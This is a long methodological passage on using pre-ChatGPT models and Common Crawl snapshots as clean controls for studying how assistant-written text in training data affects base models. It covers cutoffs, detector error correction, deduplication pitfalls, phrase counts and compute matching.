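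Searching RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA 1's corpus, is not a safe way to check whether LLaMA 1 trained on ChatGPT text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) lists crawls up to January 2023 among RedPajama's sources, so the search could find ChatGPT text that LLaMA 1 never trained on.

Llama 2 came out in July 2023, but Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, give September 2022 as its pretraining cutoff. They also mention tuning data from as late as July 2023, which was used in post-training to produce the assistant Llama 2-Chat. Anyone who mistook July 2023 for the pretraining cutoff would reject the base model unnecessarily.

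The cutoff date is still the only good evidence that Llama 2 is clean, because Meta describes the corpus only as a new mix of publicly available data. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) gives the same cutoff and also reports that the exact composition is unknown. Instruction datasets already existed in 2022, so Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out that Meta had added some.

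Cheng and colleagues also show that a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and checked which month's versions each model predicted best. For Pythia and GPT-J it was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. For LLaMA 1 it fell between 2017 and 2020, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2022, because web crawls contain many older versions of the same articles.

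The method finds the period from which most of the relevant text comes. A small amount of later text would hardly change the result, so the result doesn't show that LLaMA 1 is a cleaner control. To judge whether a control is clean, researchers need the date of the latest text in its corpus.

### Documentation and ability

The best-documented families are among the weakest. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, Touvron and colleagues report 33.6% for GPT-NeoX-20B and 26.1% for OPT-30B. LLaMA 1 reaches 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 63.4% with 65 billion. Llama 2, whose corpus is the least documented of these, reaches 68.9% with 70 billion. Part of the difference may come from exposure to multiple-choice questions during training, an effect Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, but LLaMA 1 was also trained on at least three times as many tokens as Pythia or OPT.

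A researcher therefore often has to choose between a model whose corpus anyone can search and a model that can do the task. A positive result from Pythia is very convincing because others can check the training text. Llama 2 is less likely to fail for lack of capability, so its negative results are more informative.

LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 are also useful to compare. They share a tokenizer and most of their architecture, and both have reported cutoffs before ChatGPT's release. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 35.1% to 45.3% between the two generations. More training and different data can evidently produce a ten-point gain without ChatGPT output in the training data.

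### Which models researchers can still use

Pythia is a safe choice for new work. EleutherAI released the models under a licence that lets anyone copy and share them, and Šekrst used dozens of the checkpoints in her 2026 study. The models' training text, the Pile, is less secure. One large part of it, Books3, comes from a private file-sharing site, so researchers should check whether the copy they download still includes it.

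Meta put the OPT models up to 66B online in 2022 but offered the 175B version only on request, which makes that version a poor basis for a new project. Meta released LLaMA 1 to researchers and three sizes of Llama 2 to the public. Keeping a copy of the exact files for any of these models makes it possible to repeat the experiment later.

OpenAI has never released davinci-002's weights, so Milička and colleagues had to use the model through OpenAI's API for their 2025 paper. OpenAI regularly retires old models, so anyone considering davinci-002 would need to check that it is still available, and others may be unable to repeat the work later.

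### An example: agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. If a recent base model does this, it may have learned to do so from AI assistants' replies or from ordinary human politeness. One could test for sycophancy by asking the model for the capital of Australia, both plainly and after the writer says he thinks it is Sydney, and comparing the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney". A third prompt should mention Sydney without calling it the capital, since the model may simply repeat a word from the prompt.

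1. Start with Pythia-12B, because the first thing to find out is whether human writing is enough, and its corpus is open to inspection. Keep only the questions that it answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion. A model that doesn't know the capital can't give up the right answer.
2. If the wrong opinion often changes the answer, and the mere mention of Sydney doesn't, assistant text is not necessary for this kind of agreement. The smaller models and earlier checkpoints can then show whether the habit grows with ability.
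3. If Pythia-12B keeps to the right answer, compare OPT-6.7B with Pythia-6.9B. Agreement in OPT alone would suggest that the habit comes from conversations like those on Reddit, though the two models also differ in other ways.
4. If Pythia knows too few of the answers, or neither family shows the habit, move to LLaMA 1 at 13B and 65B. A positive result there is slightly less certain because of the undated 9% of the corpus.
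5. If LLaMA 1 shows nothing either, try Llama 2 70B, the control closest to a recent model in ability. A negative result would make assistant text a more plausible cause of the recent model's behaviour, but differences in data and training could still explain it.

GPT-2 would add little to this test because it is so small, and BLOOM would be worth including only to repeat the test in other languages.

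## Choosing crawl snapshots and checking them for assistant text

An old model comes with whatever corpus its developers chose. Researchers who train their own model, or who only want to search what people wrote before ChatGPT, can instead build a corpus from old Common Crawl snapshots. The archive records the date the crawler fetched each page, so researchers can easily select text from before a given day. Choosing that day is harder, and so is noticing when later processing has distorted the old text.

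### The cut date

The two obvious cutoff dates are the end of 2021 and 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only five of the snapshots that Visokay and colleagues analysed fall between them, so using the earlier date excludes little extra text. They chose the earlier date because the GPT-3.5 models, the series behind ChatGPT, entered circulation around the start of 2022.

In June 2022, a Google engineer also published well-known transcripts in which the company's dialogue model LaMDA described a deep fear of being switched off, as Šekrst recounts. Snapshots from the second half of 2022 may contain these transcripts and articles quoting them. That would be a serious flaw in a control for studying what models say about themselves, but it would hardly matter for studying arithmetic. The end of 2021 is therefore the better default, but the later date makes sense when the control should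 match the topics and vocabulary of recent text as closely as possible.

With either date, the corpus still contains some machine-written text. People were already posting output from GPT-2 and GPT-3 before 2022, but Visokay and colleagues consider the amount negligible because few people used these models. Most of it wouldn't be assistant text, because these were base models. Machine-translated text is older and probably much more common. Its prose can be stilted, but the content comes from a human author.

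A snapshot's name gives only the approximate year and week of the crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) shows a page from snapshot 2021-43 that the crawler fetched on 15 October, in week 41. A typical crawl also lasts about two weeks, so one that began before ChatGPT's release could have ended after it. Near the cutoff date, it is safer to use each page's crawl date.

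### How much of the web is AI-written

Visokay and colleagues used all 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They sorted the websites in each snapshot into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it, and drew about 20,000 sites per snapshot. They took the whole top tier of roughly 900 sites, because a random sample would have included hardly any. They then picked pages at random from each site and got 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of text. They weighted the results to represent all such pages in the archive.

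The researchers used two programs to check whether the text was AI-written. Open Pangram is a language model trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Binoculars, which they used only on pages with English text, compares how predictable a text is to two language models and needs no labelled examples.

Such detectors make many mistakes, and old snapshots can be used to measure their false alarms. Visokay and colleagues used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as controls, in which nearly every flagged page must be a false alarm. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the English pages in the old snapshots and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms were concentrated on particular sites, which suggests that page templates set the detector off.

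These error rates make it possible to correct the later results. Suppose a share $\theta$ of pages contains AI text, and the detector flags a share $s$ of those pages and a share $e$ of the human ones. The total share of flagged pages is then

$$f = \theta s + (1 - \theta)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{f - e}{s - e}.$$

Open Pangram detected about 72.5% of fully AI-written English texts in benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. If it flags 20% of the English pages in a snapshot, the corrected share is (20 − 4.5)/(72.5 − 4.5), or about 23%. If it flags 30% of the mixed-language pages, the corrected share is only about 3%, because we would expect nearly that many flags from human text alone. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation that combines both detectors, allows error rates to differ between kinds of page, and includes the uncertainty about those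 rates in the final estimate.

The estimated share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and 8.1 points a year after that. It reached about 24% in August 2026. The slow growth until early 2023 suggests that snapshots from 2022 are almost as clean as those from 2021, apart from special cases like the LaMDA transcripts.

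The near-absence of AI text before 2022 is partly assumed, because the researchers built into their model the assumption that there was very little of it. They therefore also checked 20,100 pages from the control snapshots with Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the developer of Open Pangram. Pangram 4 flagged two pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of the 20,100, but neither of those two. This is good evidence that the old snapshots contain very little of the kind of AI text that Pangram 4 can detect.

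It also suggests that the corrected estimates are slightly too high for the early years. The researchers report a rise of 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026, which implies a starting level of about 2%, far above the 0.01% that Pangram 4 flagged. Most of that 2% is probably leftover detector error. The correction also depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, because Binoculars did little better than chance on real web pages.

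AI text is much more common on some kinds of site than on others. In August 2026 the estimated share was 29.5% for addresses ending in .com and 14.6% for .org, but only about 6% for .edu and .gov. It was 32.8% for pages in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 27.5% for the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6% for the most-linked ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. These gaps remained among pages of similar length, language and type of address.

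Government and university pages are a poor source for a clean modern corpus, because 6% is still far more assistant text than a corpus from 2021 would contain, and these pages also differ from ordinary web text in subject and tone. The differences between kinds of site are more useful for predicting where a recent corpus has picked up assistant text. A developer who favours well-linked sites will probably collect less of it than one who takes everything.

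These figures count pages, so a page with a few AI-edited paragraphs counts as much as one written entirely by a chatbot. They also leave out short posts and anything behind a login. Most importantly, they don't measure how much of the text has the form of a conversation. A travel article that ChatGPT drafted is assistant text, but it contains no user, request or refusal, so it may teach a model little about how assistants behave.

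### When a page was written and when it was crawled

The text on a crawled page must have been written by the crawl date, so a page fetched in October 2021 can't contain a sentence from 2023. Old snapshots make good controls because a crawl date before ChatGPT's release is enough to show that the text predates ChatGPT, and nobody has to establish when each page was written.

A 2026 crawl also collects pages that people wrote in 2009 and never changed. Cheng and colleagues measured this in RedPajama-V1, the open imitation of LLaMA 1's corpus. For each Wikipedia article in their study, they searched the corpus for the ten most similar documents. They kept every document that differed from some monthly version of the article by less than a fifth of its length, and assigned it to the month of the closest version. More than 80% of these documents matched versions from before 2023, even though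 the corpus includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

Some of that is unsurprising, because most of the snapshots in RedPajama-V1 are from before 2023. But Cheng and colleagues also found that a single 2023 snapshot contains many old versions of Wikipedia articles, going back as far as 2016, because other websites copy Wikipedia and don't update their copies. RefinedWeb, another web corpus, excludes Wikipedia's own address, but Cheng and colleagues still found plenty of Wikipedia text in it.

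A recent snapshot therefore mixes recent writing with older pages. Suppose that 60% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot were written or rewritten after ChatGPT's release. If 24% of all pages contain AI text, the share among the newer pages is 40%. A researcher who compares a model trained on a 2021 snapshot with one trained on a 2026 snapshot is testing the effect of going from no pages with AI text to 24%. The effect of training only on newer pages could be larger.

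A recent snapshot can be cleaned by keeping only the passages that also appear word for word in a snapshot from before the cut date. This is safer than keeping every page with an old publication date, which is unreliable because a shop can have a chatbot rewrite a product page from 2015 and leave the date as it was.

### Choosing a corpus

Few researchers process Common Crawl from scratch, because several groups have published cleaned or partly cleaned versions. The table lists the main options, with sizes in billions (B) or trillions (T) of tokens.

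| Corpus | Crawl dates | Size | Processing | Use as a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 | About 175B | Heavily filtered, English | All of it |
| RedPajama-V1 | 2019 to early 2023 | 1.2T | Filtered, with books, code and reference works added | Only without its later parts |
| RedPajama-V2 | 2014 to 2023 | About 100T | Almost raw, five languages | Snapshots up to the cut date |
| FineWeb | 2013 to 2024 | 15T | Filtered, English | Snapshots up to the cut date |

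C4 is the simplest choice because it comes from a single snapshot and all of it predates GPT-3. However, its filters remove every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark and every page that contains a curly bracket or a word from a list of obscenities. The corpus therefore contains almost no code and probably few chat logs, since people often leave out the full stop in a chat. This would make it a poor place to look for the origins of casual conversation or insults.

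The two RedPajama corpora differ greatly as controls. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain that they built the first version from one crawl snapshot for each year from 2019 to 2023, a Wikipedia copy dated 20 March 2023, and Stack Exchange posts, for which they give no cutoff. Anyone using this version as a control has to remove at least the 2023 snapshot and the Wikipedia copy, and should find out how recent the Stack Exchange posts are.

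The second version consists only of web pages, from 84 snapshots. Weber and colleagues left most of the text unfiltered and published 46 measures of quality for the documents in a large part of it. Researchers can set their own filters with these measures and apply the same ones to an old and a new snapshot, so they don't mistake differences in filtering for differences between periods.

FineWeb needs less work because Penedo and colleagues applied the same cleaning steps to all 96 snapshots, and every document includes its snapshot name and crawl date. The average snapshot yields about 156 billion tokens, so two or three would be enough for a training run as long as Pythia's. The release plan includes adding snapshots over time, so researchers should select documents by snapshot name or crawl date and not assume that a given version of FineWeb stops in 2024.

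FineWeb's smaller offshoot, FineWeb-Edu, has a subtler problem, which is that an AI assistant's preferences determined which pages it kept. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B Instruct rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens. The old snapshots in FineWeb-Edu still contain only old text, but a model trained on them could end up with a more patient, explanatory manner than one trained on the same snapshots without this selection, so ordinary FineWeb is a safer control.

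DCLM-Pool is larger than any of these, at 340 terabytes in Weber and colleagues' comparison. Its data is raw, so it suits researchers who want to do all the filtering themselves. As with FineWeb, they should select pages by crawl date instead of trusting a cutoff for the whole collection.

### The order of deduplication

The same page often appears in many snapshots, and developers usually remove the duplicates. How they do this can make an old snapshot unusable as a control, as Penedo and colleagues found while building FineWeb.

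They used a method called MinHash, which finds documents that are similar without having to be identical. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, arranged in 14 groups of eight. If two documents have a share $s$ of their runs in common, each fingerprint matches with probability $s$. The method counts the documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group, which happens with probability

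$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}.$$

The chance that two documents count as duplicates is 77% if they are 75% alike and almost 99% if they are 85% alike. A page with a few small updates therefore counts as a duplicate of its earlier version, but a page that a chatbot has completely reworded usually doesn't.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all snapshots together, working from newest to oldest and keeping the newest copy of each page. The oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text. They had expected deduplication to improve the models they trained on the corpus, but it barely helped.

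To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and discarded about 460 billion as duplicates of later text. They removed the repeats within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on what remained and another on the text that had been kept. The model trained on the discarded text did better. In the samples they read, the kept text contained more advertisements, lists of disconnected keywords and badly formatted pages.

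A likely explanation is that good pages stay online. A useful article from 2013 is still online in 2020, so the method deletes the 2013 copy and keeps the later one. A spam page that disappears after a few months has no later copy, so it stays in the old snapshot. This leaves the old snapshot with mostly low-quality pages that soon went offline.

Suppose a researcher takes a corpus deduplicated in this way, splits it at the end of 2021 and trains one model on each part. The model trained on the older part learns only from the text that deduplication left there, so it does badly at everything, including following requests. The researcher could easily conclude that assistant text had made the newer model better.

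Deduplicating from the oldest snapshot to the newest causes the opposite problem, because each recent snapshot loses the pages that already appeared in earlier ones. If 24% of a recent snapshot's pages contain AI text and half of its pages are old ones without any, removing the old half doubles the share to 48%. That snapshot would look far more contaminated than a normal crawl.

Penedo and colleagues eventually deduplicated each snapshot separately, and the released version of FineWeb uses this method, so its old snapshots don't have the problem. Researchers using other corpora should check how the makers removed duplicates. If they deduplicate a corpus themselves, they should discard everything after the cut date before removing duplicates, and treat the old and new text the same way.

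Deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves repeats between them. When Penedo and colleagues kept only one document per web address across all snapshots, they removed 71.5% of the tokens. These repeats hardly matter in a small sample. In a simulation of an extreme case, with 100 identical snapshots totaling 20 trillion tokens, almost every document in a sample of 1 billion tokens was unique, but most documents in a sample of 1 trillion tokens appeared several times. Two large corpora should therefore draw on similar numbers of snapshots, or one will contain more repeats than the other.

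### Counting telltale phrases

The crawl date is the strongest evidence that a corpus is clean, but labelling and processing mistakes happen, and some corpora include text that didn't come from a crawl. A quick check is to search for phrases that assistants use but people rarely do.

An index such as infini-gram makes this fast even for a very large corpus. It stores every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the list. For a corpus with 383 billion tokens, it takes about 39 halvings to find each one.

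Šekrst used this index to count phrases in the Pile and Dolma, and directly searched two post-training datasets, one of example conversations and one of pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Example conversations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
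| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0.00 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 225.9 | 366.4 | 105.8 | 164.8 |

The last row is a useful comparison because it is something people often say. It is more common in the two pretraining corpora than in the conversations, so a general preference for sentences with "I" in the post-training data can't alone explain the other rows.

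A good test phrase is one that hardly anyone had a reason to write before assistants existed, such as "As an AI language model". Other phrases are less reliable. "I am an AI" appears about 96 times in the Pile, which dates from 2020, and the matches could include science fiction dialogue and sentences such as "I am an AI researcher". "I don't have feelings" appears about 900 times, probably mostly in sentences about former partners. An exact search should also cover variants in capitalisation and punctuation, since it treats "As an AI" and "as an AI" as different phrases.

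The counts also give a rough idea of how much assistant text a corpus contains. In the example conversations, "as an AI language model" occurs about once every 375,000 tokens. If the assistant text in Dolma used the phrase equally often, Dolma's 730 or so occurrences would correspond to about 270 million tokens, or 0.01% of the corpus. The true amount could be much higher, because people who publish a chatbot's text as their own usually delete such phrases. It could also be lower, because people writing about chatbots often quote them.

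The main weakness of the test is that hundreds of thousands of tokens can go by without the phrase, even in a dataset made up entirely of conversations with an assistant. If a search finds nothing in a sample of 1 billion tokens, the sample could still contain about 1.1 million tokens of such conversations. That is three times the average distance between occurrences, and if occurrences are independent, a sample that should contain three has a 5% chance of containing none. The list of phrases also goes out of date as developers change how their assistants talk, so a search for phrases common in 2023 may miss much of the assistant text published in 2026.

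FineWeb labels each document with its snapshot, so researchers can draw samples of equal size from every snapshot and plot how often a phrase occurs over time. The snapshots from before 2022 show its normal frequency in human writing. Researchers can therefore also test words that people use but assistants favour, by looking for a rise above that earlier level. The samples have to be large, because at Dolma's average rate, 10 billion tokens would contain only about three occurrences of "as an AI language model".

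The same approach works for model scores. Researchers could repeat Penedo and colleagues' standard experiment for each snapshot, training two models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens each and averaging their results. If scores vary by four points among snapshots from before 2022, a three-point rise after 2022 would be weak evidence that AI text affected the scores.

### Sampling from an empty prompt

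Researchers can't count phrases in an unpublished corpus, such as those used to train Llama 2 and davinci-002. Instead, they can have the base model generate text from an empty prompt, or from only the marker that separates documents in its training data. Pretraining teaches the model to match the probabilities in its corpus, so the outputs should look roughly like random documents from it, such as a news story, part of a manual or a product review. If some outputs are conversations between a user and a helpful assistant, the corpus probably contained such conversations.

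The model should sample each token from its own probabilities. Many programs favour the most likely tokens by default, which produces the same few kinds of document repeatedly and misses the rare ones.

A second set of samples from Pythia, whose corpus is known to be clean, provides a baseline. Some human documents, such as a company's help page, look much like a chatbot's replies, and Pythia will occasionally produce text like this. The people judging the samples should not know which model wrote them. If they find apparent assistant conversations in 2% of each set, there is no sign of contamination.

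The method easily misses small amounts of assistant text. If a share $p$ of a model's samples would be assistant text, the probability of seeing none in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. If a thousand samples contain none, a share above 0.3% is unlikely. But at the 0.01% estimated for Dolma, a thousand samples would include an assistant conversation only about one time in ten. The method is much better at detecting instruction data that developers added on purpose, especially near the end of pretraining, because text seen late in training can have a noticeable effect, as it did in Biderman and colleagues' experiment with pronouns.

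Sampling from a model can also miss assistant text in its corpus, because a small model may have trained on such text without learning to reproduce it recognisably. Counting phrases in the corpus avoids this problem, so searching the corpus is always the better test if it is open.

### What a clean corpus still contains

A corpus from before 2022 has no ChatGPT replies, but it has many examples of people helping each other. In the Stack Exchange part of RedPajama-V1, Weber and colleagues joined each question to its answers and put the highest-rated answer first. Keeping only the posts from before 2022 would give a dataset that is free of ChatGPT text but closely resembles training material for an assistant. In the Pile's support chats, one person describes a problem and another suggests what to try. The wider web also has advice columns, FAQs, and replies from customer service staff who apologise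 for the inconvenience and regret that they can't help.

Clean corpora also contain text about talking machines. Novelists have written about polite, obedient and murderous robots for a century, and journalists quoted chatbots long before ChatGPT. Šekrst searched for phrases such as "the chatbot said" and found 138 matches in the Pile and 1,415 in Dolma, which is almost seven times as large. Relative to its size, Dolma has only about one and a half times as many. A model could therefore learn from the Pile alone how people expect a talking machine to behave.

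Researchers shouldn't remove this material to make the control cleaner. Deleting every helpful reply along with the chatbot transcripts would remove the text whose effect the control is meant to show.

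## Allowing for model size, training length and training recipe

Even with a clean corpus, an old model may be a poor match for a modern one, because the modern one has usually been trained for far longer and by a different method. Researchers tend to pair models by size, the one figure that appears in most models' names, but models of the same size can differ greatly in training length. Pythia-1B and OLMo 2 1B both have 16 layers and a width of 2,048 (the number of values that represent each token inside the model), but Pythia-1B was trained on 300 billion tokens and OLMo 2 1B on about 4 trillion.

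### Calculating training compute

Training compute combines size and training length in one number. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total in floating-point operations (FLOP) is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

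The sizes in models' names are too rough for this calculation. FriendliAI, a hosting company that reproduces EleutherAI's documentation, lists 405,334,016 parameters for Pythia-410M. About a quarter of these belong to the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Excluding them leaves 302,311,424. The *Pythia* paper recommends using the count without embeddings for most analyses.

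The parameter count of OLMo 2 1B has to be inferred from indirect evidence. *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives the model's compute as $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and its training length as 4 trillion tokens plus a final 50 billion, which implies about 1.44 billion parameters. The files in Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B* repository take up 5.95 gigabytes, or 1.49 billion parameters at four bytes each. The vocabulary has roughly 100,000 tokens, so two embedding tables would account for about 410 million of those parameters. The "1B" probably refers to the remaining 1.1 billion or so.

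With embeddings included, the two models that Šekrst compared come out as follows:

$$\text{Pythia-410M:}\quad 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{8}) \times (3.00 \times 10^{11}) \approx 7.3 \times 10^{20}$$

$$\text{OLMo 2 1B:}\quad 6 \times (1.49 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.05 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{22}$$

OLMo 2 1B was trained with about 50 times as much compute, with a factor of 3.7 coming from its size and 13.5 from its training length. Leaving out the embeddings lowers both compute totals by about a quarter and hardly changes the ratio.

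Some other recent small models were trained for even longer. The table also includes two of them, using figures from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data that estimates compute in the same way.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.41B | 0.3T | 740 | 7.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 0.3T | 300 | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
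| Pythia-12B | 12B | 0.3T | 25 | 2.2 × 10²² |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.49B | 4.05T | 2,700 | 3.6 × 10²² |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 9T | 9,000 | 5.4 × 10²² |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 36T | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ |

Pythia-12B is the closest Pythia model to OLMo 2 1B in compute, within a factor of two. But Pythia-12B has eight times as many parameters, and OLMo 2 1B trained on more than a hundred times as many tokens per parameter.

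Published compute figures are worth recalculating from $N$ and $D$. Ai2's table lists a 1B Llama model at $6.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, twelve times the estimate in *ÜberWeb*. A model with 1.24 billion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens would use $6.7 \times 10^{22}$, so the likely cause is a misplaced decimal point. Anyone who matched an old model to the published figure would choose one with ten times too much compute.

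### Four ways to match models

**Parameters.** Two models of equal size can store roughly the same amount of what they learn and need about the same compute to run. Matching by size doesn't control for training length or anything that depends on it, such as how many rare facts and formats appeared in the training data. It is a sensible method for two models from the same period. GPT-3, OPT and Pythia all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so equal size also meant roughly equal training compute. When an old model is matched by size with a new one, the new one has almost certainly had more training.

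**Compute.** Matching on compute removes that advantage but doesn't control for how the developers divided the compute between model size and training length. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives figures for two DeepMind models that differ in this way. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 325 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. Their compute differs by only 3%, yet Chinchilla was the better model. DeepMind concluded that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of compute. By that standard, Pythia-12B used its compute efficiently and OLMo 2 1B did not, which gives Pythia-12B an advantage that partly offsets its older data.

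Researchers can also match models by how well they predict the same text, measured in bits per byte because the tokenizers differ. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per size, so researchers can usually find one whose loss is very close to a given modern model's. The text has to be about equally unfamiliar to both models. A Wikipedia article, for example, would favour whichever model had trained on more copies of Wikipedia. Even on suitable text, two models with the same average loss can be good at different things.

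A 2026 attempt to reproduce GPT-2 illustrates the problem. Thomas, in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, trained models of about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on his own hardware. His best model had a lower loss on held-out text than OpenAI's, at 3.325 per token against 3.500. But after he gave both models the same short training on instructions and had another language model grade their answers, his scored 18.8 and OpenAI's scored 25.7. Among his own models, one with a loss of 4.17 scored 17.6, while one with a loss of 3.58 scored 10.3.

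The test text favored most of Thomas's models because they, unlike OpenAI's, had trained on similar web pages. That could explain the losses but not the lower instruction scores. Thomas suspected that OpenAI had trained for longer, so he doubled his training to 6.4 billion tokens. The score rose by about one point, no more than the grader's variation between runs. He estimates that OpenAI may have gone through 10 billion tokens about 42 times, so the experiment covers only a small part of the possible difference in training length. Still, if models this similar can differ so much after the same instruction training, equal loss is weak evidence that two base models are equally ready to follow instructions.

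**Scores on unrelated tasks.** The most direct way to match general ability is to choose models with similar scores on tasks unrelated to the behaviour in question, but a few tasks can miss large differences elsewhere. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for OLMo 2 1B before and after its last 50 billion tokens of training. The score fell from 67.8% to 66.5% on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, and rose from 67.5% to 69.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage. A researcher who used only these two tests would consider the two versions well matched, but the score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose from 3.3% to 43.8%.

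Matching on loss or task scores can also hide part of the effect of assistant text. Assistant text may have improved the new model's results, in which case the researcher will pair it with an old model that is stronger in other respects. Matching on size or compute avoids this problem because developers choose a model's size and training length before training begins. When matching on task scores, researchers should use unrelated tasks that assistant text is unlikely to help with, such as predicting the last word of a passage from a novel.

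Each method fails in its own way, so it is better to use several old models than to look for one perfect match. For example, OLMo 2 1B could be matched with Pythia-1B for size and Pythia-12B for compute. If the new model shows a behaviour far more often than both, neither size nor total compute is a likely explanation on its own.

### Regression across many models

With enough public models, researchers can use a regression instead of comparing pairs of models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used training compute to predict test scores, but the same amount of compute produces more ability in some model families than in others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) address this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using about a hundred public models and training no new ones.

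They begin with each model's scores on a range of standard tests. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, so a few numbers can summarise most of the variation. Call these numbers $S_m$ for model $m$. Within a family $f$, they rise steadily with the logarithm of compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f.$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families and reflect how efficiently each one turns compute into ability. The relationship between $S_m$ and a more complex task is the same for every family. If $y_m$ is the share of attempts that succeed,

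$$\log \frac{y_m}{1-y_m} \approx \alpha + \beta^{\top} S_m.$$

Ruan and colleagues developed this method to predict what larger models will be able to do. To study assistant text, one could add a term $\tau A_m$ to the second equation, where $A_m$ is 1 if the model's corpus contained assistant text and 0 if not. The coefficient $\tau$ would measure how much more often the newer models show the behaviour than their general ability predicts. This still matches models on test scores, so assistant text can bias the estimate by raising $S_m$.

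The larger problem is that models from the same family are not independent. All the Pythia models share a corpus, a tokenizer and a team of developers, so anything peculiar to Pythia appears eight times in the data. In a regression with 40 models from four old families and four new ones, ordinary statistical software would count 40 observations, but for the effect of assistant text the number is closer to eight. Eight families can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even if every new family outscored every old one, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 70, or 1.4%. With three families on each side, it would be 1 in 20.

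A common remedy is to give each family its own constant, which absorbs everything its members share. That doesn't work if either all or none of a family's models were trained on assistant text, because the constant then absorbs the effect of that text too. It is better to calculate one result per family, compare them, and then repeat the analysis with each family left out in turn. If the effect vanishes without Qwen, it may be due to something particular to Qwen, such as its deliberately added instruction data.

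The old and new models also need to overlap in ability or compute. Otherwise, the regression has to extrapolate the old models' behavior to levels that none of them reached. LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 are valuable because they help provide this overlap. By the same formula, LLaMA 1 65B used about $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and Llama 2 70B about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$. The second figure is almost the same as that of Qwen3-4B in *ÜberWeb*, a model with about a seventeenth of the parameters.

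### Testing for a capability floor

None of these methods helps if the old model is too weak for the task, as some of Pythia's smaller models clearly are. *Pythia* includes tests on arithmetic and factual questions, and the models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did badly even late in training and with up to 16 solved examples in the prompt. The examples used a plain question-and-answer format, so a lack of assistant text can't explain the poor results.

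A researcher can detect a floor by adding a control behaviour, which should be about as difficult as the one under study but common in older writing. Suppose the behaviour under study is asking what the user means before answering an ambiguous request. For the control, the researcher could write the start of a scene in which a customer asks for "the blue one" when there are two, and count how often the model has the shopkeeper ask which. The two prompts should be similar in length and require equally long replies. If the old model has the shopkeeper ask in 55% of cases but asks a user in only 5%, it has the necessary ability, and the researcher can look for another explanation. If both rates are 5%, the researcher can't conclude anything about assistant text from the test.

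To make sure the control isn't much easier than the behaviour being studied, researchers can adjust the prompts until modern base models show both at similar rates. They should do this before testing the old models, so that they can't choose a control because it gives a more interesting result.

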